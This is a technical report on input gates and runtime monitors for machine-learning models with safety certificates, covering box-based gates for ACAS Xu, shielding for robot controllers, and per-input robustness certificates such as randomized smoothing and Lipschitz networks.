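# Input gates and runtime monitors for certified machine-learning systems

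## What a certificate promises and what an input gate adds

An input gate is software that checks each input to a machine-learning model and either accepts or refuses it before the model acts on it. When the gate refuses an input, a fallback takes over, which may be a lookup table, a simpler controller, a person or a safe stop. Engineers use gates with models that have a certificate, which is a proof or statistical guarantee that the model has a stated property under stated assumptions. A certificate rarely covers every input the model could receive, so the gate keeps the model from acting on inputs the certificate doesn't cover.

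Engineers want certificates because testing can miss failures. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural networks to steer an agent past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world, then picked the five best. None of the five hit anything in 100 random trials. But a verification program, which reasons about a whole set of inputs instead of sampling from it, found an input for each of the five that leads to a collision with a wall. Among hundreds of networks with near-perfect test records, the group found none that was safe on its entire input space. An engineer can realistically hope only for a model that is provably safe on part of that space, plus some other way to handle the rest.

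### Two meanings of "certified"

In regulated industries, "certified" usually refers to a decision by an authority. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, describes how much the practice varies. Nobody certifies individual pieces of car equipment, but a new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms. In rail, an independent assessor examines the safety case before anyone can apply for approval. In aviation, the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function. The white paper uses "certification" broadly, whether or not an external authority is involved.

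Researchers in verification mean something narrower, a mathematical result about a model. Such a result can support an application for approval but covers only part of what approval requires. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a literature review that found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives, and that no single method is sufficient at all levels of criticality. The objectives are also still changing. The European and American aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, have issued initial guidance on AI, and EASA was consulting on a further revision when the paper was written. This report calls the mathematical result a certificate and the authority's decision an approval.

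### The certificate as a conditional

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *f(x)* the model's output. A certificate then has this form:

> Under assumptions *A*, for every *x* in *D*, the property *P(x, f(x))* holds.

*D* is the verified region, the set of inputs for which someone established the result. *P* relates an input to an output, for example "if the obstacle is this close, the command is to brake". *A* is every other assumption the argument depends on, such as how the vehicle responds to a command.

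To prove the part about *D*, a verification program searches for a counterexample, an *x* in *D* for which *P* fails. The certificate holds if the program proves that none exists, but if it finds one, the model is unsafe somewhere in *D*. The search can also run out of time, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a "yes" from the verifier as always right, while a "no" may mean a counterexample, too much uncertainty or an expired time limit. Verified regions tend to be smaller than the set of inputs on which the model behaves well.

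The assumptions, *A*, are easier to overlook. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, about a mathematical model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, about a physical system in its surroundings. In the paper's formulation, the abstract guarantee and the assumptions together imply the operational one. If the assumptions fail, the theorem is still true of the model, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the physical system.

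*NNV* (2020), a paper on a verification tool of the same name, examines a neural cruise controller that must keep its distance from the car ahead. The network was trained on a linear model of the vehicle, and under that model it performed well except when the lead car started slowly. With the same network and starting conditions but a nonlinear vehicle model, verification found the system unsafe in every case. Checking that the starting speed was in the permitted range would not have revealed the difference, because only the assumed physics had changed.

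### Three kinds of certificate

A proof over a region covers infinitely many inputs at once. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a short specification. The controller receives the car's position *p* and returns a velocity *v*. For every *p* > 0, the proof must show that *p* + *Tv* > 0, where *T* is the length of one control step. A car at a positive position is then still at a positive position one step later, and the same argument applies to the next step. The proof assumes that the car travels at velocity *v* for the whole step.

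A robustness certificate covers the neighbourhood of a single input. Here *D* is a small ball around *x*, such as a photograph together with all slight alterations of it, and *P* requires the classification to stay the same throughout the ball. This has the same logical form as a proof over a larger region, but the certificate for one photograph does not apply to another unless that one also lies inside the ball. The certified classification can also be wrong, since the model may mislabel the original photograph and everything else in the ball in the same way.

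A statistical guarantee bounds an error rate rather than holding for every *x*, so individual answers may still be wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes a trained classifier, a sample of labelled data and a target error rate *r*, and constructs a rule for abstaining that keeps the error rate among answered inputs at or below *r*, except with a small permitted probability *δ*. The crucial assumption is that inputs met in use follow the same distribution as the sample. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption, and note that when it fails, the confidence offered by conformal prediction, a related family of statistical methods, can no longer be trusted.

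Some certificates that look like region proofs are statistical. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, use a sampling-based procedure to divide the input space of a small robot safety network into certified and uncertified parts. They guarantee that, with probability at least *δ* (here a high number), at most a fraction *ρ* of the certified volume is unsafe. A robot may spend more time in some parts of that volume than in others, so the bound on the rate of violations in operation multiplies *ρ* by the certified volume and by the highest density with which the robot visits any one place. With *ρ* = 0.001 and a certified share of 0.9, the bound is 0.09 percent for a robot that spreads its time evenly and 4.5 percent for one that concentrates fifty times as heavily on some small area.

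### What the gate adds

Write the gate as a function *g* with *g(x)* = 1 for "accept" and *g(x)* = 0 for "refuse", and write *b* for the fallback. The gated system *h* is

> *h(x)* = *f(x)* if *g(x)* = 1, and *h(x)* = *b(x)* if *g(x)* = 0.

Suppose the certificate holds, every input the gate accepts lies in *D*, and the fallback satisfies *P(x, b(x))* on every input the gate refuses. Then, under *A*, the gated system satisfies *P(x, h(x))* on every input.

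The proof has two cases, since the gate either accepts or refuses any input *x*. If the gate accepts *x*, then *x* lies in *D*, so the certificate guarantees *P(x, f(x))*, and *h(x)* is *f(x)*. If the gate refuses *x*, then *h(x)* is *b(x)*, which satisfies *P* by assumption.

The result is elementary, but it extends the guarantee from inputs in *D* to all inputs. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions in *A*, along with any that the fallback needs. Much of the difficulty moves to the fallback, which must satisfy *P* on exactly those inputs for which nobody could prove that the model does.

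*P* in this argument concerns one input and one output. A requirement that extends over time, such as "the car stops before it hits anything", fits only if *P* is phrased step by step, for instance as "the system can still stop from the next state". Otherwise the certificate may describe the model braking to a standstill, while in practice the gate hands control to the fallback partway through.

With a statistical guarantee, the same construction gives an average error rate. If the gate accepts a share *c* of inputs, the model errs on a fraction *r* of those, and the fallback errs on a fraction *s* of the rest, then the gated system errs on *cr* + (1 − *c*)*s* of all inputs. At *c* = 0.9, *r* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.05, the system's error rate is 1.4 percent, compared with the model's 1 percent on accepted inputs. The fallback handles a tenth of the inputs but produces more than a third of the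 errors.

The aircraft collision-avoidance prototypes of Christensen and colleagues fit the theorem closely. Their reference is a table of advisories to pilots, and the full table is too big for current avionics. A small network reproduces most of it, and *P* is agreement with the table. The developers run the network on every point of the table's grid and store each point it gets wrong, with the right answer, in a much shorter table that serves as the fallback. In the best configurations, the network handles at least 97 percent of the points. The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. "Every input" here means every grid point, so readings between grid points need separate treatment.

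### Soundness and coverage

A gate is sound if it accepts only inputs inside the verified region *D*. Soundness is the first premise of the proof above. A sound gate may still reject some inputs in *D*.

A gate that refuses every input is sound, because it accepts nothing outside *D*, and the theorem applies to it. But the gated system then always uses the fallback and never uses the model. Such a gate has no coverage, which is the share of inputs met in use that a gate accepts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* defines coverage as the probability mass of the region that the selection rule does not reject. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to fix a minimum coverage in advance and look for the lowest error rate compatible with it. A gate that accepts every input has full coverage but is sound only if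 *D* is the whole input space.

A sound gate accepts only inputs in *D*, so its coverage cannot exceed the share of real inputs that fall in *D*, however well the gate is designed. Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar point about monitors: if a proof assumes zero measurement noise, a monitor of that assumption will raise alarms almost constantly on a real system, and those alarms will predict very little.

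Coverage varies considerably even between models trained for the same task. In the study by Corsi, Amir and colleagues, the network acts alone in regions where it is provably safe, and elsewhere a shield checks each decision and replaces unsafe actions. In the two-dimensional world, the shield was active for 28.6 to 44.5 percent of decisions, depending on the network, so coverage was 55.5 to 71.4 percent. In a robot-navigation task, coverage ranged from 38.3 to 98.7 percent. The higher figures call for some caution because the researchers identified the safe regions for that task by sampling instead of formal proof. Their gate also deliberately gives up some coverage to make the lookup fast, by merging tens of thousands of small unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions include some safe inputs, so the only errors merging can cause are needless refusals.

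### A braking network

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied a network that brakes a car for a stopped vehicle ahead. The state consists of a distance from 0 to 60 metres and a speed from 0 to 30 metres per second, and the car must come to rest before the distance reaches zero. They cut this space into 10,000 cells. For their convolutional network, running at 20 decisions a second, simulation exposed 3,463 cells as unsafe, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 stayed undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, have since proved another 1,116 safe. The verified region is now 3,785 cells, or about 38 percent of the grid, with 2,752 cells still open. (A car does not visit all cells equally often, so this is not a coverage figure.)

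In a simpler case, suppose the obstacle is always 60 metres away and the network's only input is the speed. The network outputs one constant deceleration, and a proof shows that for every speed from 0 to 30 metres per second, this deceleration is enough to stop within the 60 metres. Stopping from a speed *v* requires a deceleration of at least *v*²/120, which is 3.3 metres per second squared at a speed of 20 and 7.5 at a speed of 30. The gate accepts readings from 0 to 30 and refuses all others, so it is sound and accepts the whole verified region.

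When a reading of 34 arrives, the gate rejects it, and the fallback must then brake at 9.6 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. Whether the car can brake that hard depends on the fallback, not the gate, but the gate has prevented the model from acting on an input outside its certificate.

Now suppose the car is travelling at 34 metres per second but a faulty sensor reports 20. The gate accepts the reading because it cannot distinguish a false 20 from a true one. The network may then brake at 3.3 metres per second squared, which is enough to stop a car travelling at 20, but this car reaches the obstacle at 27.5 metres per second. The proof was correct, and the gated system satisfied *P* on the input it received. The collision happened because one of the assumptions in *A* was false, namely that the reported speed is the car's actual speed.

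The original benchmark also assumes linear vehicle dynamics, and it replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images, because nobody can write down the set of all images a real camera might produce. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. A gate on distance and speed does not test whether the dynamics are linear or whether the generated images represent real ones.

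In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can settle assumptions about an environment until the environment is fixed, so the assumptions have to be checked during operation. This supports runtime monitors in general, which are components that check a running system against some condition, and an input gate is only one kind. The survey by Li and colleagues gives a first idea of how much of *A* an input gate can enforce. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and labeled them by subject. Of the labels, 6.0 percent concern the declared set of states within which a claim holds, which is the kind of condition a gate tests directly. Another 8.5 percent concern sensing and perception, and 53.8 percent concern the fidelity and structure of the mathematical models. These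 figures count what authors wrote down, not what goes wrong in use, and Li and colleagues found that authors often leave their assumptions about sensors unstated.

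## Building an exact gate when inputs have few dimensions

An exact gate accepts every input in the verified region and refuses all others, so it has the highest coverage a sound gate can have. Engineers can build one when the model's input is only a few numbers, because they can divide the whole input space into boxes and decide whether the gate should accept each box before deploying the system.

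A box is a range for each input, such as a distance between 10 and 12 metres together with a speed between 5 and 6 metres per second. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the input space into boxes that leave no gaps.
2. Run a verifier on each box to check whether the model satisfies *P* everywhere in it.
3. Store every box that fails, including any box the verifier couldn't decide.
4. At runtime, find the box that contains the current input.
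5. If that box is on the list, switch to the fallback. Otherwise, let the model act.

The verified region *D* is the union of the boxes that passed. The first three steps run once, offline, and can take days. The last two run at every decision, so they must be fast.

A list of failures is short if the model is mostly right, but a gate that uses one accepts every input not on the list. A reading beyond the outer edge of the grid is in no failed box, so the gate needs a range check before it checks the list. The range check must also stop missing readings, which software often represents as NaN ("not a number"). In standard floating-point arithmetic, every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A range check written as "refuse if *x* is below the minimum or above the maximum" therefore lets NaN through, while "accept only if *x* is at least the minimum and at most the maximum"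 stops it.

### The ACAS Xu hybrid

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) followed this procedure for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft and the time until they lose vertical separation. From these values and the previous advisory, lookup tables give a score for each of five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

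Damour and colleagues report that the tables take up about 4 GB. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, documentation for a commercial verification tool, gives 2 GB for the tables and about 3 MB for a set of 45 small networks that can replace them. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and vertical separation.

Damour and colleagues trained their networks on the whole table and tested them on the same data, encouraging overfitting because the only aim was to reproduce the table. The better of the two designs they kept still chose the table's advisory only 95.8 percent of the time. The figure fell to 89.2 percent for aircraft within 20,000 feet and 75.6 percent within 500 feet, where a mistake is most dangerous. One difficulty is that the costs jump at some distances, and small networks fit these jumps badly. At very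 short range, the costs of different advisories are also nearly equal, so a small error in a cost can change which advisory the network chooses.

The hybrid design therefore puts a gate, which Damour and colleagues call the check module, in front of the networks. The fallback is made up of the parts of the original table that cover the failed boxes.

### When a box passes

The edges of the boxes are the grid values of the table, so the table has entries only at the corners of each box. Anyone using the table between corners has to interpolate, and MathWorks warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. Damour and colleagues avoid choosing a scheme. In their test, a box *l* passes if

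> decisions NN(*l*) ⊆ decisions LUT(*l*)

The left side is the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set that the lookup table gives at the corners. Suppose the table has "clear of conflict" at five of a box's eight corners and "weak left" at the other three. The box passes if the network gives only those two advisories inside it, regardless of where it gives each one. It fails if the network gives "strong left" at even one point.

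This test covers the readings between grid points, which the prototypes of Christensen and colleagues do not, but it is more lenient at the grid points. In the example, the test allows the network to give "clear of conflict" at a corner where the table has "weak left". The test guarantees that the system's outputs match the table's only in boxes where all the corners agree, which make up 87 percent of boxes, although Damour and colleagues write that the outputs will be exactly the same. This leniency may help explain how a network that matches 95.8 percent of table entries can pass on 99.5 percent of boxes, although the two figures may not cover the same speeds.

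### Verifying 304,000 boxes

To prove that a box passes, a verifier has to show that no advisory outside the table's set has the lowest cost anywhere in the box. Damour and colleagues first used DeepPoly, a fast verifier that computes bounds on the network's outputs over a box. If the bounds show that some permitted advisory always has a lower cost than every forbidden one, the box passes. The bounds are wider than the true range of outputs, so when they overlap, DeepPoly returns "unknown". They then ran two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on the unknown boxes. These are complete, meaning that with enough time they either prove the property or find a counterexample.

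With the time to loss of vertical separation set to zero, five inputs remain, and the table's grid divides them into 36.784 million boxes. (The paper prints this as "36,784.10⁶", with a decimal comma.) Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 boxes, 121 times fewer, by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left only distance, angle and heading. They chose these speeds as the worst case most of the time, but the gate does not check that the aircraft are flying at those speeds.

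DeepPoly settled 77 to 79 percent of the boxes in about 15 minutes, or 3 milliseconds per box. Reluplex and Planet then needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest, or about 3 seconds per box. The boxes DeepPoly settled were those where the advisories' scores were far apart. The boxes it couldn't settle were mostly where ACAS Xu orders an avoidance turn.

The group compared its own two designs with a network from the earlier paper that introduced Reluplex:

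| Network | Parameters per network | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes | List of failed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 13,305 | 24,057 | 7.9% | 564 kB |
| regular50 | 15,855 | 6,912 | 2.3% | 162 kB |
| decreasing128 | 28,229 | 1,664 | 0.5% | 39 kB |

These are shares of boxes, so they don't measure the gate's coverage in flight. Since the networks are least accurate at short range, the gate probably refuses more often during a close encounter than the table suggests.

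### How much memory the gate needs

A three-dimensional box has a lower and an upper value for each input. These six numbers take 24 bytes at 4 bytes each, so the earlier network's 24,057 failed boxes take 577,368 bytes, or 564 kB (at 1,024 bytes to the kB). The same calculation gives the sizes in the other two rows. However, the paper's text gives 974 kB for the earlier network and 4.1 and 4.0 kB for the new ones. At 24 bytes per box, those sizes would mean about 41,600, 175 and 171 failed boxes, which contradicts the paper's counts. The tabulated sizes match the counts, so they are the ones to use.

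The paper's sizes for the networks also look wrong. It lists 102.6 MB for the earlier set of 45 networks, but their 598,725 parameters take only 2.3 MB at 4 bytes each. The printed figure is 45 times larger, so the paper seems to have multiplied by the number of networks twice. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, a later presentation from the same research group, gives 3 MB. With the corrected sizes, the list of failed boxes for the earlier networks is about a quarter of the networks' size, and the list for decreasing128 is less than 1 percent of its networks' size. Choosing decreasing128 over regular50 adds about 2 MB of parameters and saves only 123 kB of list, so it uses more memory overall, but its coverage makes it worth having.

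The gate can also use less memory than any of the three lists by storing one bit per box for "pass" or "fail". The boxes form a grid, so software can compute a box's number directly from the input. For 304,000 boxes the bits take 37 kB, and the lookup takes the same time however many boxes fail. Three bits per box, or 111 kB, would be enough to store one of the table's corner advisories for every box, and the result would pass the box test everywhere without any network. At fixed speeds, the networks therefore save no memory, but they do supply a cost for each advisory, which the stored advisories lack.

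By 2023 the group had also verified the version with variable speeds. The earlier network would have needed more than a year of computation. Pagetti reports that an adversarially trained network took 29 days and passed on 34,352,549 of the 36.784 million boxes, or 93.4 percent. A network built with deel-lip, a library that limits how fast a network's output can change, reached 92.9 percent in three days. The storage format matters more in five dimensions. Listing the adversarially trained network's 2.4 million failed boxes at 40 bytes each would take 93 MB, while storing one bit for every box would take 4.4 MB.

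### Splitting only where it helps

A uniform grid uses boxes of the same size everywhere, even where the network's advisory never changes. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes a more selective method for networks that take four numbers as input and advise pilots to climb or descend. The method starts with one box that covers the whole input space. If the verifier finds that the network can give more than one advisory in a box, the method splits the box and checks the parts, until each part has a single advisory or reaches a minimum size.

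They saved further time by first running the network on the corners of each box. If the corners give different advisories, the box must be split anyway, so the method skips the verifier. The method also splits only the inputs along which the advisory changes between adjacent corners. This version took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds when every input was split each time. Katz and colleagues estimated that a uniform grid of the smallest boxes would take 16,000 seconds.

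Katz and colleagues made their partition to bound the probability of a collision, but a gate can use it too. The boxes vary in size, so software can no longer compute a box's number directly. It can store the splits as a tree and follow the tree down to the right box, making a few comparisons at each level.

### Calling an expensive fallback less often

The ACAS Xu fallback takes little computation because it looks up the right answers in an existing table. Many controllers have no such table, so their fallback has to compute a safe action at runtime. The shield that Corsi and colleagues used in their 2024 work on verification-guided shielding works this way.

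A shield can run at every step without a gate, but this is slow. In the two-dimensional obstacle world, a permanent shield made each of the five selected networks 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5.3 to 11.0 percent of their actions. The slowdown was partly due to the test setup, since the shield had 1,000 formulas to check and the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

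These five networks had completed 100 random trials without a collision. When the researchers measured the shield's effect, the networks collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent without the shield and never collided with it. If those rates are per trial, even the worst network has a better than even chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

To find out where the shield was unnecessary, the group first used a sampling program, ε-ProVe. It tests random points in a region and provisionally labels the region safe if it finds no violation. Otherwise, it either splits the region or labels all of it unsafe. This took 4 to 8 minutes per network. A complete verifier, Marabou, then checked all the provisionally safe regions, which took 1.4 to 2.3 hours in total, and the group reclassified any region with a counterexample as unsafe. The published pseudocode doesn't specify what happens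 if Marabou runs out of time. No query could have timed out here, because the whole step took less than the three-hour limit for a single query, but a sound gate has to treat an undecided region as unsafe.

An average of about 60,000 unsafe regions remained before the group merged them. Running the shield only inside the merged regions cut the slowdown to 13.1–21.5 times. On the robot-navigation task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times.

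The gate itself adds computing time. For one of the navigation networks, the shield was active in only 2.1 percent of steps. If looking up the region took no time, computing time should have risen by about 7 percent, but it rose by 80 percent. Differences in run length may explain some of that gap, but most of it is probably due to the lookup.

Rejecting an input has a milder effect here than in ACAS Xu, where the table replaces the network whenever the gate rejects an input. With shielding, the network still proposes an action after a rejection, and the shield blocks that action only if it is unsafe.

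### Box edges and rounding

Neighbouring boxes share an edge, so a reading can lie exactly on the border between a box that passed and one that failed. Damour and colleagues use closed intervals, which include both end points. The proof for the passed box then covers its border, so the gate can safely assign the reading to either box. Corsi and colleagues, in one of their examples, use half-open intervals, such as 0 ≤ *x* < 1 next to 1 ≤ *x* ≤ 2, which put every reading in exactly one box. The gate must then treat the end point as the proof does. If the verifier proved the property only for *x* < 1 and the gate accepts *x* ≤ 1, the gate is unsound at *x* = 1. A simple solution is to verify closed boxes and use half-open ones for the lookup.

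Rounding can move a reading across the border between two boxes. Suppose that a failed box begins at 0.1 and the sensor reports 0.099999999. A gate that works in double precision places the reading just below 0.1, in a box that passed, and accepts it. But if the network works in single precision, it rounds the reading to about 0.1000000015, which is inside the failed box. The network then processes a number that the gate did not check. To prevent this, the gate should test the exact number that the network receives, after any scaling and rounding. The engineer can also enlarge every failed box slightly, which barely reduces coverage.

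The network's own arithmetic is also inexact. Jia and Rinard (2021) note in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that verifiers which analyse a network's internal computation are vulnerable to floating-point error. The code in the aircraft may also differ slightly from the code the verifier analysed. Pagetti reports differences of about one millionth between the group's generated C code and the original network. Such differences matter only when two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a careful engineer would require the permitted advisory to win by a margin. In their 2024 work, Corsi and colleagues typically used a margin in the opposite direction, counting a violation only if the wrong action won by a set amount. The region they label safe can therefore include inputs where the wrong action narrowly wins.

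Jia and Rinard avoid most of these problems by changing the network's input. Before each decision, software replaces the input with a fixed representative of its box, such as the centre. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so an engineer can run it on every one. For ACAS Xu at fixed speeds, this takes 304,000 runs. The method works for any kind of network, and if the runs use the same code and hardware as the aircraft, the results include every rounding error. However, the system gives the same answer throughout a box, even close to its edge.

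### Why the method fails for images

Dividing each of *n* inputs into *k* cells gives *k*ⁿ boxes. With ten cells per input, five inputs give 100,000 boxes, which DeepPoly could process in about five minutes at the speed it reached on ACAS Xu. Ten inputs give 10 billion boxes, which would take nearly a year. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Even with only two cells per pixel, dark and light, there would be about 10²³⁶ boxes.

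Katz and colleagues point out that even with selective splitting, the number of boxes in their method grows exponentially in the worst case, and that the method will not scale well to images. Checking a box's corners also becomes impossible for images, because a box in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. An engineer can't use a few large boxes instead, because a box that fixes only a handful of pixels contains pictures of almost anything, and a useful property is unlikely to hold for all of them.

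### Keeping images out of the verified network

A robot that uses a camera can still have a box-based gate if the network that needs verifying never receives the image. In June 2026, Corsi and colleagues applied this approach in FEARL, a design for robots that run on foundation models, which are large pretrained models that process images and language. The foundation model converts the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety network, with two layers of 32 neurons, takes that list and readings from a few safety sensors and outputs the robot's action. Only the safety network needs a certificate. The safety requirement must hold for every list the foundation model could produce, so the certificate does not depend on whether that model interprets the scene correctly.

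The group tested FEARL in three simulated settings, using two different foundation models for the indoor one:

| Task | Safety readings | Certified share of input space | Actions the shield replaced | Success rate without shield | Success rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 11 | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 11 | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
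| Outdoor | 3 | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shield reduced the share of runs that violated a safety requirement from as much as 2.7 percent to zero. The certified share is a poor predictor of how much the shield interferes. Of the two indoor versions, the shield replaced about nine times as many actions in the one with the larger certified share. That version's success rate also fell by 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about 1 percent of its actions. A run can last 500 steps, so 1 percent may amount to several interventions per run.

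FEARL's gate has only a statistical certificate because the group relied on ε-ProVe alone, so it is not exact in the sense that the ACAS Xu gate is. With 99.99 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume is unsafe. The partition is also coarse because the group allowed at most 20 successive splits, an average of fewer than two for each of the 11 sensor readings.

The researchers then tested the indoor task on a real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 27.8 percent of runs without it. The success rate was 61.1 percent both with and without the shield. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, since a robot that collides in 15 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of no collisions in 18 runs.

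On the real robot, a range check on the laser scanner's readings would never reject anything, because the software clips every distance to between 0 and 3 metres before the safety network receives it. The software also replaces any missing reading with 3 metres, the same value the robot would get if nothing were nearby.

FEARL also works only for requirements that an engineer can express in terms of the safety sensors, such as keeping a distance from obstacles. Corsi and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. To follow that rule, the robot has to recognise the cup in the image.

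## Certifying each input as it arrives

When engineers can't divide the input space into boxes, as with camera images, the gate can try to compute a robustness certificate for each input as it arrives. It accepts the input if it can prove that the model gives the same label everywhere within a distance *r* of it, and refuses the input otherwise. The verified region is the set of all inputs that would pass this test, and the system doesn't have to store it.

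Most of the work below measures distance as the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. A distance of 0.5 allows a change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every value, or half the full range in just one value.

The certificate shows that the label is stable near the input, though the label may still be wrong. This stability protects against small alterations. If someone changes an image by at most *r* and the gate accepts the changed version, the model gives both versions the same label, because the original lies within *r* of the changed one.

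### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned into a standard method, works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier many times:

1. Make noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value.
2. Classify a small batch of copies to pick a candidate label, then classify a fresh batch of *n* copies and count the votes for that label.
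3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound *p* on the label's true share of the vote. The bound may be wrong with probability at most *α*.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the label with the radius *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

The formula comes from a fact about Gaussian noise. If a label has probability *p* when the noise is centred on one input, it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*) when the noise is centred on another input at distance *d*. This lower bound is above one half when *d* is less than *R*.

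*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) lists the settings Cohen and colleagues used as *n* = 100,000 and *α* = 0.001. With *σ* = 0.5, the procedure gives these results:

| Votes for the top label | Lower bound *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | radius 1.91 |
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.897 | radius 0.63 |
| 50,300 of 100,000 | 0.498 | abstain |
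| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | radius 0.38 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.44 | abstain |

The procedure can abstain even when one label has a majority, as it does at 50,300 votes out of 100,000. Using fewer copies also shrinks the certified radius, even when the vote share stays at 90 percent. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that the average loss in certified accuracy is at most roughly *z*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of copies and *z* is 3.09 for *α* = 0.001. This is about 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies and 1 point for 100,000.

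*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing with 576 copies took 3.8 seconds per photograph on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 copies would take about 11 minutes. The error probability *α* applies to each input separately, so with *α* = 0.001, a system that certifies 10,000 inputs a day may issue up to 10 invalid certificates daily on average.

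### Networks with a "not certified" class

Another approach avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the output by more than *Ld*. If the top label's score leads the runner-up's by a margin *m*, the label cannot change when the input moves by less than *m*/(√2·*L*). With *L* = 1 and a margin of 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. According to the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), once *L* is known, the certificate requires only a single run of the network.

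For ordinary networks, *L* is unknown. Engineers can get an upper bound by multiplying the layers' constants, but the product is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, and a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.007. Researchers therefore design networks whose layers barely stretch distances, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distance exactly.

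*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the refusal into such a network by adding a class that means "not certified". The score of this class is the highest that any rival label could reach, relative to the top label, within the chosen radius. If this class scores highest, the network refuses the input. Training penalises refusals as well as wrong answers, so the network learns to keep its margins wide.

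The resulting property is global robustness. *Position* (2025) defines it to mean that any two inputs within a distance *ε* of each other get the same label, or the model abstains on at least one of them. A model with two or more labels must therefore abstain on some inputs, because a strip where it abstains has to separate the regions it labels differently.

The gate is sound only if *L* is an upper bound. According to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), the fast estimate that Leino and colleagues used in training is not guaranteed to be one. The paper keeps their overall approach but computes the bounds after training, with a formally verified program. Anyone who deploys such a network needs a similar step, since an estimate of *L* that is 20 percent too low makes every radius 25 percent too large.

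For years, Lipschitz networks had at most about 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with 1 to 2 billion. On ImageNet, these larger networks improved certified accuracy over earlier ones by up to 8 percent at a radius of 1, and accuracy was still rising with model size.

### How many inputs these gates refuse

Zhang and colleagues measured how many unaltered CIFAR-10 images various gates refuse. SortNet is a network with *L* = 1 by construction, and VGG16 is an ordinary image classifier:

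| Required radius | SortNet, its own certified radius | SortNet, margin test | VGG16, estimated *L* | VGG16, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% | 29.5% | 60.2% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% | 74.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 92.7% | 100.0% |

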